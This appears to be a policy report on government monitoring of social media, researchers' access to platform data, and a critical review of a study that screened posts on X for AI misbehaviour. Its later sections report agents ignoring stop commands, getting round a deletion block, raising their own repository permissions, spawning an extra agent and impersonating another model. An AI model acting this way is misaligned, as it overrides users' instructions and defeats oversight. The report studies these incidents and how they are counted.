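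Soldiers also followed protest groups such as Viruswaarheid and the Yellow Vests for months, according to NL Times' *Defense secretly data mining among Dutch since start of Covid crisis* (2020), which summarised an investigation by the newspaper NRC. The police and the national counter-terrorism coordinator received reports.

In the Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Brief van de Minister van Defensie* (2021), the defence minister told parliament that the army had assumed it needed no separate legal basis to study society as a "phenomenon" through open sources. The army had taken technical and organisational steps to keep personal data out, but some came in anyway as "bycatch". The ministry's data-protection officer, the Functionaris voor Gegevensbescherming Defensie (2021), analysed 80 of the reports. The officer found that the unit had skipped the required data-protection impact assessment and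 had sent personal data outside the ministry. Some reports included individuals' political views, taken from news stories. The Onderzoekscommissie LIMC found no evidence that analysts had searched for particular people or kept profiles, and judged the scale of the processing to be limited.

The army had a legal basis for creating the LIMC but not for its activities, and the inquiry concluded that this would have been true even if the LIMC had handled no personal data. Dutch armed forces may act inside the country only with a legal task and the government's approval, which for help to civil authorities usually follows a formal request. Officials spent months discussing a possible request from the counter-terrorism coordinator while the LIMC kept sending out reports. Army lawyers had warned of serious problems, but their commanders had not taken the warnings seriously enough.

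The minister stopped the work on 27 November 2020, twelve days after NRC's article. She told parliament that she had known the unit existed but had given no mandate for this data processing (Dutch Ministry of Defence, 2021). She apologised in May 2021. A later defence minister, Kajsa Ollongren, accepted the inquiry's conclusions in *Brief van de Minister van Defensie* (Dutch Ministry of Defence, 2023).

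The government now wants to supply the missing legal basis. Its defence readiness bill, *Regels over de gereedstelling van de krijgsmacht (Wet op de defensiegereedheid)* (Tweede Kamer, 2026), would let the armed forces gather knowledge about "relevant trends and developments" in society where they operate or may operate. They could not normally aim this work at specific people, though commanders could do so in some cases with the minister's approval. They could use bulk datasets only if the intrusion on privacy was limited. The Raad van State (2026), which advises on Dutch legislation, had asked for a maximum retention period. The bill sets it at two years, which the minister could extend twice by up to two years each time.

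The bill would provide a clearer legal basis than the LIMC had, but a broad one. It would replace the GDPR's individual rights with narrower ones. The campaign group Stop Wapenhandel (2025) objected to an earlier draft because it would allow the ministry to collect personal data on a much larger scale. This time the government assessed the data-protection effects in advance, in a document on Internetconsultatie.nl that draws on the inquiry into the LIMC.

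### The UK's Counter Disinformation Unit

The British government set up its Counter Disinformation Unit in 2019 to counter foreign interference in European elections. *UK minister defends government's rebranded Counter Disinformation Unit* (Attenborough, 2024), from the Free Speech Union, reports that the unit began monitoring posts by members of the British public during the pandemic. According to Sir John Whittingdale, a former minister who had dealings with the unit, some of this work was a response to false claims about the causes of Covid that had led people to attack mobile phone masts.

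The unit's reports went further than that, with criticism of government policies and individual ministers appearing in documents labelled as disinformation reports, according to *Government's secret counter-disinformation policies revealed* by the civil liberties group Big Brother Watch. The group used subject access requests, which let people ask an organisation for the data it holds about them. The data-protection regulator, the ICO (2024), handled the matter as an "incident" and closed it with a formal letter to the department responsible.

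The unit worked inside a government department, and no statute of its own defined whom it could watch. In October 2023 it became the National Security Online Information Team (NSOIT). According to a ministerial answer quoted in Powerbase's *Counter Disinformation Unit*, the team's revised remit covered foreign states, risks to elections, and the use of AI and deepfakes. In April 2024 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published *National Security Online Information Team*, a privacy notice for the team's open-source work. These changes made the team's purpose clearer, but ministers can change the remit again without a vote in parliament.

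NSOIT still exists and, according to correspondence summarised by Beyond the Vote (2026), monitors open sources for threats to British democratic processes and may refer content to platforms. At a Foreign Affairs Committee hearing in April 2026, recorded in *Disinformation diplomacy* (2026), Whittingdale asked the minister, Kanishka Narayan, how many posts the team had flagged in the past year and what share the platforms had removed. Narayan declined to answer, arguing that the figures could help hostile actors. The committee's chair replied that this made it "a little difficult" to hold him to account.

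An AI monitoring team would have less need for such secrecy, since disclosing how many posts the team collected would not help a chatbot misbehave. It could also avoid NSOIT's most contentious activity by never asking platforms to remove posts, which it would need as evidence about the AI system.

### VIGINUM and the French preference for decrees

France created VIGINUM in July 2021 to detect foreign digital interference. The service belongs to the General Secretariat for Defence and National Security, which reports to the prime minister. Its founding decree limits its target to operations that involve a foreign state or other foreign body, directly or indirectly. These operations must use artificial or automated means to deliberately spread plainly false or misleading claims on a large scale, and the claims must be capable of harming the nation's fundamental interests.

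A second decree, of December 2021, authorises VIGINUM to collect personal data automatically from publicly accessible online platforms. It sets out the purposes, the kinds of data and the time limits, and rules out facial recognition and voice identification. The French data-protection authority, CNIL, gave an opinion on the decree before the government adopted it and can inspect VIGINUM's work. An ethics and scientific committee, chaired by a member of France's highest administrative court, monitors it too. The committee is attached to the same secretariat as VIGINUM, so CNIL provides the more independent supervision.

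VIGINUM publishes some of its investigations. In 2024 it described Portal Kombat, a network of websites spreading pro-Russian content. Outsiders can check such reports, unlike NSOIT's referrals. VIGINUM's definition of interference would also have excluded much of what caused trouble in the Netherlands and Britain. It doesn't cover a Dutch protest group or a British critic of a minister unless a foreign operation is behind the posts. VIGINUM still operates, and the government's 2026–2030 strategy against foreign digital interference sets out a wider framework for this work (EU DisinfoLab, 2026).

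The same narrow definition would prevent VIGINUM from monitoring ordinary AI failures, such as a coding agent deleting a customer's files, because they are not foreign interference. PEReN, a state service that gives French regulators technical help with digital platforms, is a closer model for this work. Soon after PEReN began work in 2020, a platform refused it access to a data channel meant for researchers. Platform terms also forbade automated collection. An amendment in the records of the Assemblée nationale was meant to give PEReN's studies a secure legal basis. A decree in the Journal officiel (2025) now specifies how PEReN may collect platform data for its experiments.

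France took a similar route. When its tax and customs authorities wanted to use data that people had made public on online platforms, the finance ministry first consulted CNIL (2021) on a draft decree. This approach is slow, and technology may change before a decree is issued, but analysts then know what they are allowed to do.

### How far the Observatory's safeguards go

The UK-funded Loss of Control Observatory handles the same kind of personal data. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) describes how the Observatory's researchers at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience studied transcripts that people had posted on X. They remove usernames, display names and user IDs before analysts see the posts, and they use only language models whose providers do not keep the inputs for training. They also reason that users shared the posts willingly, to raise concern and draw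 their peers' attention to AI misbehaviour, and they treat the posts as offered for peer review.

Removing account names is useful because analysts can judge most transcripts without knowing who posted them, but it does not make the data anonymous. Anyone with the exact wording of a post may be able to find the original through a search engine, and a screenshot can still show an email address or a colleague's name. The team also has to collect the names before it can remove them. A researcher who wants to verify a transcript by asking the user for the full log needs to know whom to ask. A separate, locked list linking case numbers to accounts would allow this without showing names to everyone.

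The rule about training reduces the risk that a model will memorise a private detail and repeat it to a stranger. But the provider still receives the post and may store it for other reasons, so the contract should also limit storage and access.

The assumption about users' intentions is the weakest of the safeguards. Some users do post to warn people, but others want a refund, a laugh or attention for their own product. Even a user who wants everyone to know about a deleted database may not want a government-funded project to keep the screenshot. The EDPB's position on consent supports this concern, and other people who appear in the screenshot haven't agreed to anything. The researchers could still make a good case for using the posts on public-interest grounds, which don't require guessing each user's motives. Their privacy section gives no legal basis, retention period or way for users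 to object, and a state body would have to settle all three.

### Whether paying a think tank changes the state's duties

Like Bollinger and colleagues, Shaffer Shane and colleagues see it as an advantage that people outside government can do this work without special powers. An independent think tank that chooses its own questions and publishes its results is also less likely to end up monitoring a minister's critics, and it can refuse if an official asks it to. Its legal basis may be legitimate interests and its own freedom to do research. If the government receives only totals and anonymised cases, it never holds the personal data.

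A government could use a grant to obtain information that it could not lawfully collect itself. Data-protection law addresses this by assigning responsibility according to who makes the decisions. According to the EDPB, a contractor that scrapes on a client's documented instructions may be only a "processor", while the client remains the "controller" with the main legal duties. If the two decide on the purpose and methods together, they share responsibility. A client that obtains a finished dataset is responsible for its own use of the data.

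Most of the LIMC's processing of personal data took place in a media-monitoring tool that gave analysts summarised results. When the Dutch Ministry of Defence later tightened its checks on buying such products, the minister told parliament that final responsibility stays with whoever requests or uses them. The US Privacy Act similarly requires an agency to apply the Act to a system of records that a contractor runs on its behalf. British officials would likewise gain little by asking a contractor to follow someone's account, since the contractor would be acting for the state.

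Funding alone therefore doesn't make the state responsible for every post that a think tank saves. The state becomes more responsible when officials choose the search terms, ask for particular cases or receive material that identifies people. A grant agreement can keep the roles separate by leaving the research design to the think tank and barring officials from requesting users' identities. It should also cover emergencies, when a ministry may want to contact a user whose agent is out of control. The think tank could pass on the ministry's message and let the user decide whether to reply.

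### A worked assessment for one project

Suppose a UK department wants to know whether coding agents keep working after receiving a stop command. It plans a three-month pilot covering six products, using public bug reports and posts on X. The project would collect people's data without their knowledge, so the team carries out a data-protection impact assessment before its first search.

| Issue | What the team finds | What it decides |
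|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | The department has an AI safety function, but nobody has checked whether it extends to collecting posts | Lawyers identify the function in writing, or the pilot does not start |
| Necessity | Bug reports cover programmers well and other users poorly | Search bug reports first; on X, search only for the six product names together with phrases about stopping |
| Sensitive data | Screenshots may show health details, customers' names or passwords | Blur these on arrival; delete the post if it makes no sense without them |
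| Identity | Analysts rarely need names, but may need to ask for a log | Keep account names in a separate list that two people can open |
| AI screening | An outside model would read every post | Use a provider whose contract forbids training and limits storage |
| Notice | Most posts will prove irrelevant, while some will enter case files | Publish a notice before starting; write to each user whose post enters a case file |
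| Retention | Rejected posts have no further use | Delete them after 30 days, and case files after a year unless a live investigation needs them |
| Surveillance | Checking one user's story could turn into watching that user | Read only the thread about the incident; ask a lawyer before going further |

The team then tests the plan on an awkward case, a nurse's post saying that her hospital's coding agent kept changing a rota after she told it to stop. Her screenshot shows three colleagues' sick leave. The team blurs the names and the reasons for absence, keeps the times of the command and the later changes, and writes to the nurse. She asks the team to delete its copy of the post because her employer might recognise it. The team could argue that the public interest outweighs her objection, but it already has two bug reports of the same fault, so it deletes the copy and relies on those.

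Halfway through the pilot, a senior official asks for a list of the accounts that complain most about an AI assistant the department uses in its own services. The team refuses because the list would not help answer the question about stop commands and would turn a study of software into a file on the department's critics. The official can have a count of complaints by product instead.

After three months, the team compares its sources. It can justify continuing the search if the posts on X revealed faults missing from the bug reports. If they only added examples of faults the team already knew about, the search no longer passes the necessity test, and the team stops collecting posts.

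## Getting data as platforms restrict access

Until early 2023, a university researcher with an approved project could collect up to 10 million posts a month for free from Twitter, now X. Researchers used the company's application programming interface (API), which lets software request data on the platform's terms. Twitter ended free academic access that year, and in August 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking public posts on Facebook and Instagram. *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026) describes a "post-API" environment in which researchers have fewer ways to meet a growing demand for independent evidence.

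A monitoring team with a sound legal basis still needs a way to get the posts. It has six main options.

| Route | What it gives | Cost | What it forbids or leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid API | Posts that match a search, often within minutes | A fee per post, or a contract | Uses that the platform's terms prohibit; volumes above a cap |
| Researcher programme | Public posts, sometimes only inside a secure workspace | Often free, after an application | Applicants outside research; often, copying the data elsewhere |
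| Legal right of access | Public data, and internal records for vetted researchers | Months of legal and administrative work | Questions outside the law's purposes |
| Scraping | Whatever a web page shows a visitor | Programming, servers and legal advice | Pages behind a login; many platforms' terms forbid it altogether |
| Data donation | A person's own records, often complete | Recruiting and helping volunteers | Everyone who doesn't volunteer |
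| Archives | Pages as they looked on earlier dates | Usually free | Pages that nobody saved or that an owner had removed |

### What the main platforms still allow

Meta replaced CrowdTangle with the Meta Content Library, which is open to approved academic and non-profit researchers. Most newsrooms, which had relied on CrowdTangle, don't qualify. Researchers do much of their analysis inside a controlled environment, so they can't simply copy posts into an incident database. A ministry would probably have to fund a university team that qualifies.

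Reddit is useful for AI oversight because many programmers and chatbot users discuss faults in AI systems there. In July 2023 it began charging heavy users $0.24 per 1,000 API requests. It had already cut off Pushshift, an archive many researchers depended on. Small non-commercial projects could still use the API for free, but since November 2025 new developers have needed Reddit's approval.

Reddit also sued Anthropic in June 2025, alleging that the company's bots had kept visiting the site after Anthropic said it had blocked them from doing so. In October it sued the AI search company Perplexity and three other firms, accusing them of taking Reddit posts from Google's search results. Between the two lawsuits, Reddit said it would stop the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine from saving most of its pages, because AI companies had used the archive to get around its restrictions. This also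 deprives analysts of archived copies that could show what a deleted complaint said.

GitHub, where programmers share code and file bug reports, remains comparatively open. Its API has long allowed anyone with a free account to make 5,000 requests an hour. Each search returns at most 1,000 results, so analysts have to split a broad search into date ranges. GitHub's policies let researchers scrape public, non-personal information if they publish their results openly. GitHub may be a better place than X to start a study of coding agents.

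*Beyond Disinformation* (2026) notes that Bluesky provides an open API. Developers can follow a live stream of its public posts for free. Users may still object to how others use their posts. In November 2024, a Hugging Face employee published a dataset of one million Bluesky posts for machine-learning research and withdrew it after an outcry.

### What the Observatory's posts would cost today

X used to sell API access through monthly plans at $200 and $5,000. It has since moved to charging for each item, as Duong (2026), in *X replaces its $200 entry-level API plan with a pay-per-use model*, records. X lists a price of $0.005 for each post read. The Loss of Control Observatory's study used 3,391,950 posts from five months, so the same collection would now cost:

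3,391,950 × $0.005 = $16,959.75

That is about $24 for each of the 698 incidents that Shaffer Shane and colleagues identified, excluding the cost of analysts and the language models that screened the posts. A government department could easily afford this, but many doctoral students could not.

Pay-per-use customers can read at most 3 million posts in a monthly billing cycle, according to X. A team that bought the whole collection at once would exceed this cap by 391,950 posts, but it could spread the purchase over two cycles or negotiate an Enterprise contract, which X prices only by quotation. A team that collected the posts as they appeared would average about 678,000 a month. Even the busiest month would probably have stayed below one million, if the total rose in line with the posts that passed the Observatory's first screening. Both the current cap and the 2 million limit in an earlier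 version of X's *How billing works* would therefore allow the project.

X charges again for a post that a team downloads twice, unless both downloads happen on the same day. A team that corrects its search terms a week later and downloads everything again therefore pays another $17,000. It can reduce this risk by first testing the search on a few days of posts. X also sells counts of matching posts for a cent or less per request, so a team can estimate the bill before it buys any posts.

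Permission to use X's data could be harder to get than the money to pay for it. Duong reports that X intends the pay-per-use plan for hobbyists, prototypes and small applications, and that commercial users still need an Enterprise plan. X's developer terms have also long barred public bodies and their contractors from using its data for surveillance, which includes tracking users or their posts. A ministry would be wise to get X's written agreement, even if it is studying chatbots rather than users. X also belongs to the same corporate group as xAI, which develops the chatbot Grok, so a company whose product the team is monitoring can raise the price of the data or cut off access.

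### The European right of access

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives some researchers a legal claim to data that a platform might otherwise refuse to share. It covers only services that the European Commission has designated as "very large" online platforms or search engines, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The same article also lets regulators demand the data they need to check whether a service is obeying the Act.

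Under Article 40(12), researchers apply directly to a service for data that is already public. They can work for a non-profit body as well as a university, but they must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and show that they need it.

Article 40(4) covers data the public can't see, such as moderation records and exposure logs, which record what users were shown (Ohme and Seiling, 2026, *Finally, Access*). Applicants must meet the same conditions and belong to a research organisation, according to the text in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 40 DSA*. They must also make their results freely available, but they don't have to be based in the EU. A national regulator vets them, and the regulator in the country where the service is established makes the decision. For most large platforms, that country is Ireland.

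In July 2025, the Commission adopted a delegated act, a detailed regulation that sets out how vetted access should work. Researchers now apply through a central portal, which opened that October, and services must publish catalogues of the data they hold. But *Puppets or partners?* (2026) notes that the act leaves open which categories of data the services have to provide. In a September 2026 lecture, the information scientist Katrin Weller described the catalogues so far as superficial, according to Bruns (2026) in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*.

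Both routes are for research into "systemic risks" in the EU, such as threats to elections, public health or fundamental rights. These risks must stem from the service that holds the data. A team could use Article 40 to study how X spreads false medical advice. It would have a much weaker claim to X's posts if it were studying another company's coding agent, because X didn't cause the agent's faults. A government that wants the posts for that purpose will probably still have to pay.

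### How the requests have fared

Services have delayed or refused many requests for public data. Among tracked applications, X rejected about three quarters, while TikTok approved about three quarters. Approved applicants still may not get everything that ordinary users see. According to *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026), services decide for themselves which formats, account types and historical records fall within Article 40(12). A feed without images would be nearly useless for work like the Observatory's, which depends heavily on screenshots.

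Requests for internal data have gone worse. In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe their team's request for TikTok data, filed on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened. They wanted to study how people made money from political content during Romania's 2024 presidential election. The Irish regulator refused the request in February 2026, finding that it failed five of seven criteria. It found that the applicants had not proved they were researchers, although they worked full-time at universities, because their documents were not in one of its official languages. The team had applied through the Dutch regulator and expected Dutch law to apply, but the Dutch regulator's assessment was only advisory.

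Goanta and Iamnitchi now advise universities to treat an application as a legal procedure and bring in lawyers, data-protection officers and security staff from the start. This advice is sensible, though it favours institutions that already have these specialists.

National regulators had received 49 applications for data access by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026) quotes a Commission official as saying at the time that no researcher had yet obtained access. Weller said in mid-September that regulators had still approved none of the applications. Earlier that month, *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) said the campaign group AlgorithmWatch was already using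 vetted access to study Google's AI-written search summaries. However, AlgorithmWatch's own *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?* describes only a request.

The Commission has been tougher about public data. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, its first penalty under the Act, partly for restricting researchers' access to such data. eucrim's *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* explains that X's terms barred researchers from scraping public information, and its official access procedure put further obstacles in their way. The other two violations concerned X's paid checkmarks and its advertising records.

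X's companies and Elon Musk filed three court challenges on 16 February 2026, according to Heise's *Elon Musk's X takes action against EU million-euro fine for DSA violations*. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Case T-120/26* (2026) summarises one of them, in which X.AI Holdings argues that Article 40(12) doesn't contain the duties the Commission read into it about how much data to provide and how to provide it. If the court accepts this argument, every designated service will have more freedom to offer researchers a narrow feed.

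### What ChatGPT's designation will open up

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, and Reddit and Roblox as very large platforms. ChatGPT is the first chatbot to be designated (Schumacher 2026, *EU puts ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under stricter rules*), although Grok is built into X, which the Commission designated in 2023. The three newly designated services must comply with the stricter rules by January 2027, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*.

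The Commission relied on the figure of 159.1 million EU users of ChatGPT's web search. Many people use the chatbot without searching the web, and Vermeulen and Lemoine say it is unclear how far the duties extend to those conversations. They suggest that ordinary chat might count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess. If it does, vetted researchers could request internal records about, for example, the medical advice ChatGPT gives to minors. Researchers will probably learn less through Article 40(12), since most chatbot conversations are private.

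Reddit's designation could be useful sooner. From January, eligible researchers will have a legal claim to access public Reddit posts if they can connect their research question to a systemic risk on Reddit itself.

### The UK's plans

British researchers have no comparable right yet. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 gives ministers the power to create one for research into online safety. In September 2026 a taskforce set up by Smart Data Research UK, a publicly funded programme, recommended going further, with clearer guidance on scraping in the public interest, common standards for data donation and a new statutory body to accredit researchers and manage secure access (Gardener, 2026, *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data*).

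Boutopoulou, the report's lead author, says that officials must still settle the new body's governance, funding and technical design. Clearer guidance could come much sooner than the body itself. The taskforce also expects researchers to keep needing platforms' own APIs for real-time data, which an emergency AI monitor would need most. A power limited to online safety research may not cover a coding agent that deletes a company's files, so anyone drafting the rules for AI oversight should address that early.

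### Donated conversations and public share links

In data donation, people download their own records from a service and give them to researchers. This works well for studying chatbots because a complete conversation can show an earlier instruction that a screenshot leaves out. But volunteers may differ from other users, and their conversations can contain other people's private information. Most donations also arrive after the events they record, so they are better for studying a known fault than for spotting a new one.

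Share links are a less formal source of data for researchers. Users create them to let others read a stored chatbot conversation, often to show a colleague how the chatbot solved a problem. In 2023, software researchers collected links that developers had posted on GitHub and the forum Hacker News. Their dataset, DevGPT, contained 29,778 prompts and responses.

In July 2025, *Fast Company* reported that Google searches turned up thousands of shared ChatGPT conversations, some about users' health and relationships. Users had ticked a box to make the chats discoverable, but some apparently hadn't understood what that meant. OpenAI removed the option within a day or so and began working with search engines to take the pages down. Its security chief said the feature gave people too many chances to share things by accident. In August, *Forbes* found that search engines had indexed more than 370,000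 conversations with Grok, whose users had received no warning that sharing a conversation would make it searchable.

The Dutch investigator Henk van Ess found copies of more than 100,000 ChatGPT conversations preserved in the Wayback Machine, and *The Washington Post* used his list to analyse 47,000 of them. The newspaper reported that ChatGPT began its answers with some version of "yes" almost ten times as often as with "no". This is useful evidence on whether ChatGPT agrees too readily, and no company had to approve the study.

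OpenAI's decision protected people who had exposed their private lives without meaning to. It also removed the easiest way for outsiders to find conversations that nobody had publicised. Analysts can still open share links posted on X, but people usually post them because something remarkable happened. Ordinary conversations, which show how a chatbot normally behaves, are now much harder to find.

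A company could preserve more of this evidence without exposing its users. For example, a separate button could let users send a conversation to accredited researchers while keeping it out of search engines. A government team working with the archived copies would have to consider that some users withdrew the originals as soon as they learned strangers could read them.

### What the courts have said about scraping

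A team without an API or a legal right of access may consider scraping. The best-known US case concerns hiQ, a company that copied public LinkedIn profiles. A federal appeals court found in 2022 that this probably did not break the country's main anti-hacking law, because anyone could view the pages without a password. But a lower court held later that year that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment against it.

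Other companies have had more success against such agreements. In January 2024 a California judge ruled that Meta's terms did not stop Bright Data, a data-collection firm, from scraping public pages while logged out. In May another judge dismissed X's complaint against the same firm. He reasoned that X did not own its users' posts and could not use state law to give itself copyright-like rights over them.

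X also sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that had scraped posts for a report criticizing X. A judge dismissed the case in March 2024 after finding that X was trying to punish the group for its speech, and X appealed. These rulings make scraping public pages while logged out the safest approach in the US, but they don't give anyone a right to the data. X now hides most of its search results from visitors without an account, and creating one means accepting its terms. Since November 2024, those terms have required users to pay X $15,000 for every million posts they view in a day without permission. X charges $5,000 for the same number through its API.

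EU copyright law lets research organisations copy works for computer analysis if they have lawful access to them, and contracts can't override this right. British law has a similar rule for non-commercial research. Neither rule removes data-protection duties or lets researchers bypass technical barriers.

### When a change in access looks like a change in behaviour

Suppose a team searching X finds 40 incidents of a coding agent ignoring stop commands in June and 18 in July. The developer released an update on 1 July, and a minister wants to announce that it worked. But on the same day, the API the team uses to collect posts began leaving out some posts with images. Most of the team's evidence comes from screenshots, so the missing posts could explain some or all of the drop.

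The team can check this by running the same kind of search on an unrelated subject as a control. If a search for complaints about printers, also limited to posts with images, returned 1,000 posts in June and 450 in July, the same 55% drop would reduce 40 incidents to 18 with no change in the agent. The team then couldn't credit the update with the decline. It also couldn't conclude that the update had failed, since people might have complained less about printers in July.

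To make such checks possible, analysts should log every collection as it happens, including the exact search, the part of the API used, the payment plan and cap, any errors and the number of posts returned. They should compare this number with X's count of matching posts. They also need a dated copy of the platform's terms. Open Terms Archive, where Duong recorded X's price change, keeps a public history of terms for many services.

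| Access change | How it could mislead analysts | A way to check |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot makes sharing harder | Incidents appear to fall | Compare reports based on share links with those based on screenshots |
| A platform raises its volume cap | Incidents appear to rise | Recount using only the number of posts the old cap allowed |
| A forum blocks an archive | Older incidents seem to disappear | Compare saved copies with the archive's current holdings |

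When a team knows about a change in advance, it can run the old and new methods side by side for a month and compare the results. If it has no warning, it should mark a break in the chart at that date and not calculate a trend across the break.

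## Collecting and screening conversations that users post

A team that can buy posts from X still has to find the few that show an AI system misbehaving. For the Loss of Control Observatory's study, Shaffer Shane and colleagues narrowed nearly 3.4 million posts down to 698 incidents, using a keyword search, two language models and a procedure for merging duplicate reports.

### The keyword search

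The researchers collected posts that matched this query:

AI term AND (scheming term OR reaction term) AND (image OR chatbot link)

The AI terms are mostly names of products and companies. There are more than 1,000 scheming terms, most of them variants of 175 base terms, which range from technical phrases such as "gradient hacking" to everyday words such as "lie" and "sneaky". The reaction terms include "yikes", "Skynet" and a skull emoji. If a programmer posted "Told Codex to stop and it kept deleting files, wtf" with a screenshot, the post would match because it names an AI product, mentions deletion and includes an image. It would match even without the mention of deletion, because "wtf" is a reaction term.

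The researchers wanted transcripts and expected most to appear as screenshots or shared links, so the query leaves out complaints written in plain text, however detailed.

Some terms are very broad, such as "plan", "problem" and "feedback". "Agentic" is on both the AI list and the scheming list, so an advertisement containing that one word and a product picture could match. The published base terms include "delete" and "destroy" but not "wipe", "erase" or "overwrite". The search could therefore miss a calm report that Cursor wiped a code repository, but would catch the same report if the user added "holy crap". This makes it more likely to collect posts from alarmed people, even before a model reads them.

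### Two models with opposite instructions

A fast, cheap language model first rated each post's connection to scheming as none, low, medium or high. To miss as little as possible, the researchers told it, "When in doubt, rate it higher." The screen still removed 94.6% of the posts.

The screen may have been stricter than that instruction suggests. Shaffer Shane and colleagues use the definition of a "high" rating to describe the posts that passed, which implies that they dropped posts rated "medium", including accounts of worrying behaviour with limited evidence. They mention attaching images only when describing the next step. If the cheap model saw only text, it had little information for rating a post in which a user wrote "wow" above an alarming screenshot.

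A stronger model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, then read the remaining posts and their images and scored each post from 0 to 9. Early versions of the prompt had produced inflated scores, so the researchers told the model to choose the lower score when it was unsure between two and to treat doubtful cases as ordinary errors. They also listed common false alarms, including hallucinations, complaints about political bias, jokes, advertisements and behaviour that users had deliberately provoked.

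The researchers kept posts that scored at least 5 on this scale. Without a screenshot, the programmer's post about Codex would score 2 under one part of the prompt and 0 under another. If a screenshot showed the deleted files but not the order to stop, the post might score 3 or 4, because the programmer may never have given a clear order. If it showed both the order and the later deletions, the post could score 5 or 6. If the agent had also claimed to have stopped while it carried on deleting, the score might reach 7 or 8.

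### Merging reports of the same event

Summer Yue's runaway email agent alone accounts for 112 of the 895 posts that scored 5 or more, or one in eight.

To merge such duplicates, the researchers first used software to group posts with similarly worded summaries, which reduced the 895 posts to 809 groups. They then joined groups that named the same product and the same kind of action (for example, Claude and deleting data) if the posts fell within 60 days of each other and were worded at least slightly alike. This left 690 groups.

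Joining groups this way can create chains. If a December post matches one from January, and the January post matches one from March, all three end up together. This combined six users who had lost different data to Claude into a single incident. The researchers therefore inspected every group with three or more posts. They separated those six cases, divided a group of five posts about Replit, and merged two groups about the same event. The final count was 698.

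They seem to have overcounted the incidents in the Replit posts, which they put at five. By their own descriptions, two of the five were later reports of events already in the group, and another was a round-up of failures by several companies' agents. One of the events appears to be the Replit database deletion of July 2025, three months before the study period began. These errors barely change the total, but they are in the groups that were inspected most closely. The study also lists Claude Opus 4.6 as its software for "manual review", so a model may have done some of the inspecting.

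### Why 183,420 is not a count of scheming

| Stage | Number | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Posts collected from X | 3,391,950 | |
| Posts that passed the cheap screen | 183,420 | 5.4% |
| Posts that scored 5 or more | 895 | 0.5% |
| Incidents after merging duplicates | 698 | 78% |

The study's 183,420 conversations were posts that had only passed a screen meant to let doubtful cases through. The stronger model then scored more than 99% of them below 5. The abstract calls them all "transcripts", which could lead readers to think the study found scheming in every one. The glossary more clearly describes them as reports that may or may not be credible.

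Satyen K. Bordoloi, a journalist who criticised the study in an essay for the technology company Sify, made a different mistake with the same figure. He divided 698 by 183,420, got about 0.39%, and concluded that AI systems show no scheming 99.61% of the time. The 183,420 posts had already been selected by a search for alarming words and a screen for alarming content, so they are not a sample of ordinary AI use. The percentage therefore depends on how the posts were filtered and does not measure how often AI systems scheme.

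Bordoloi's other objection, that users tend to post their strangest conversations, is sound. He suggests randomly sampling the ordinary chats of about 100 users instead. That could show how often a behaviour occurs, though 100 users would probably be too few to catch uncommon ones.

Other readers treated the reports as confirmed events. Common Dreams, a US news site, wrote that chatbots were scheming "nearly five times as often" as in October, but the study measured a 4.9-fold rise in reported incidents. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026), an AI-generated database entry, records the whole study as one "AI incident". A note in the entry says the 700 cases "confirm realized harm", but a post could score 5 even if no one had been harmed.

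### What a score of 5 means

Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored 5, 152 scored 6, 29 scored 7, one scored 8 and none scored 9. In the incident that scored 8, an agent publicly shamed a software maintainer who had rejected its code.

Almost three quarters of the incidents therefore only just met the threshold. To score 5, a post must include a transcript or screenshot of behaviour that looks disobedient, covert or both, and scheming-related behaviour must be a more plausible explanation than an ordinary fault. But the evidence may be partial, the behaviour minor or the source somewhat doubtful. A well-documented act of minor disobedience and a poorly documented act of serious deception can both score 5.

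The prompt described scores of 7 to 9 as ones that should, added up over time, reliably indicate trends. Only 30 incidents, about six a month, scored that high, so the study's main count relies on lower scores, which the prompt does not describe as reliable in this way.

The model also seems to have counted incidents more loosely than its instructions allowed. In one of the incidents counted, Google's coding tool Antigravity deleted everything on a user's D: drive after the user asked it to clear a cache. Shaffer Shane and colleagues write that the tool "misinterpreted" the instruction, which is an ordinary error under their own rules. They acknowledge that limited ability may also explain several of the most harmful cases, and that scheming is hard to establish in any single incident.

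The UK's AI Security Institute, which funded the Observatory, makes a similar point about research on worrying AI behaviour, noting that a model might delete important material because its instructions conflicted or because it misunderstood them. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025), researchers at the institute had already warned about weak standards of evidence, comparing research on AI scheming with earlier attempts to teach apes language. They thought those attempts had failed partly because researchers never made clear what would count as evidence. The Observatory's published scale partly addresses that criticism, since critics can examine its definition of a 5 and dispute it.

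### Behaviours found and not found

| Behaviour | What the study reports |
|---|---|
| Disobedience | An agent blocked from deleting files found another way to delete them |
| Taking extra access | A Gemini agent changed its own permission for a code repository from read to write |
| Creating other agents | Gemini, in a planning-only mode, reportedly started a second agent that could edit code |
| Deceiving users | A Kimi agent passed itself off as Claude Opus for seven hours |
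| Mistaking real use for a test | Gemini's written reasoning treated an ordinary request as a test |
| Protecting its goals from change | No explicit case |
| Giving reasons that differ from the real ones | No clear case |
| Underperforming on purpose in tests | None |
| Feigning good behaviour during training | None |

The table uses some labels loosely. Shaffer Shane and colleagues classify the second Gemini agent's behavior as self-replication, but an agent that starts a helper has not necessarily copied itself. They also suggest that coding agents that keep writing code against instructions might be protecting a goal, but such agents might instead have lost track of the instructions.

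The researchers attribute the last two absences to their source, since both behaviours occur in tests or training, which users on X don't see. The method also misses any deception that users don't notice, because they wouldn't know to post a screenshot of it.

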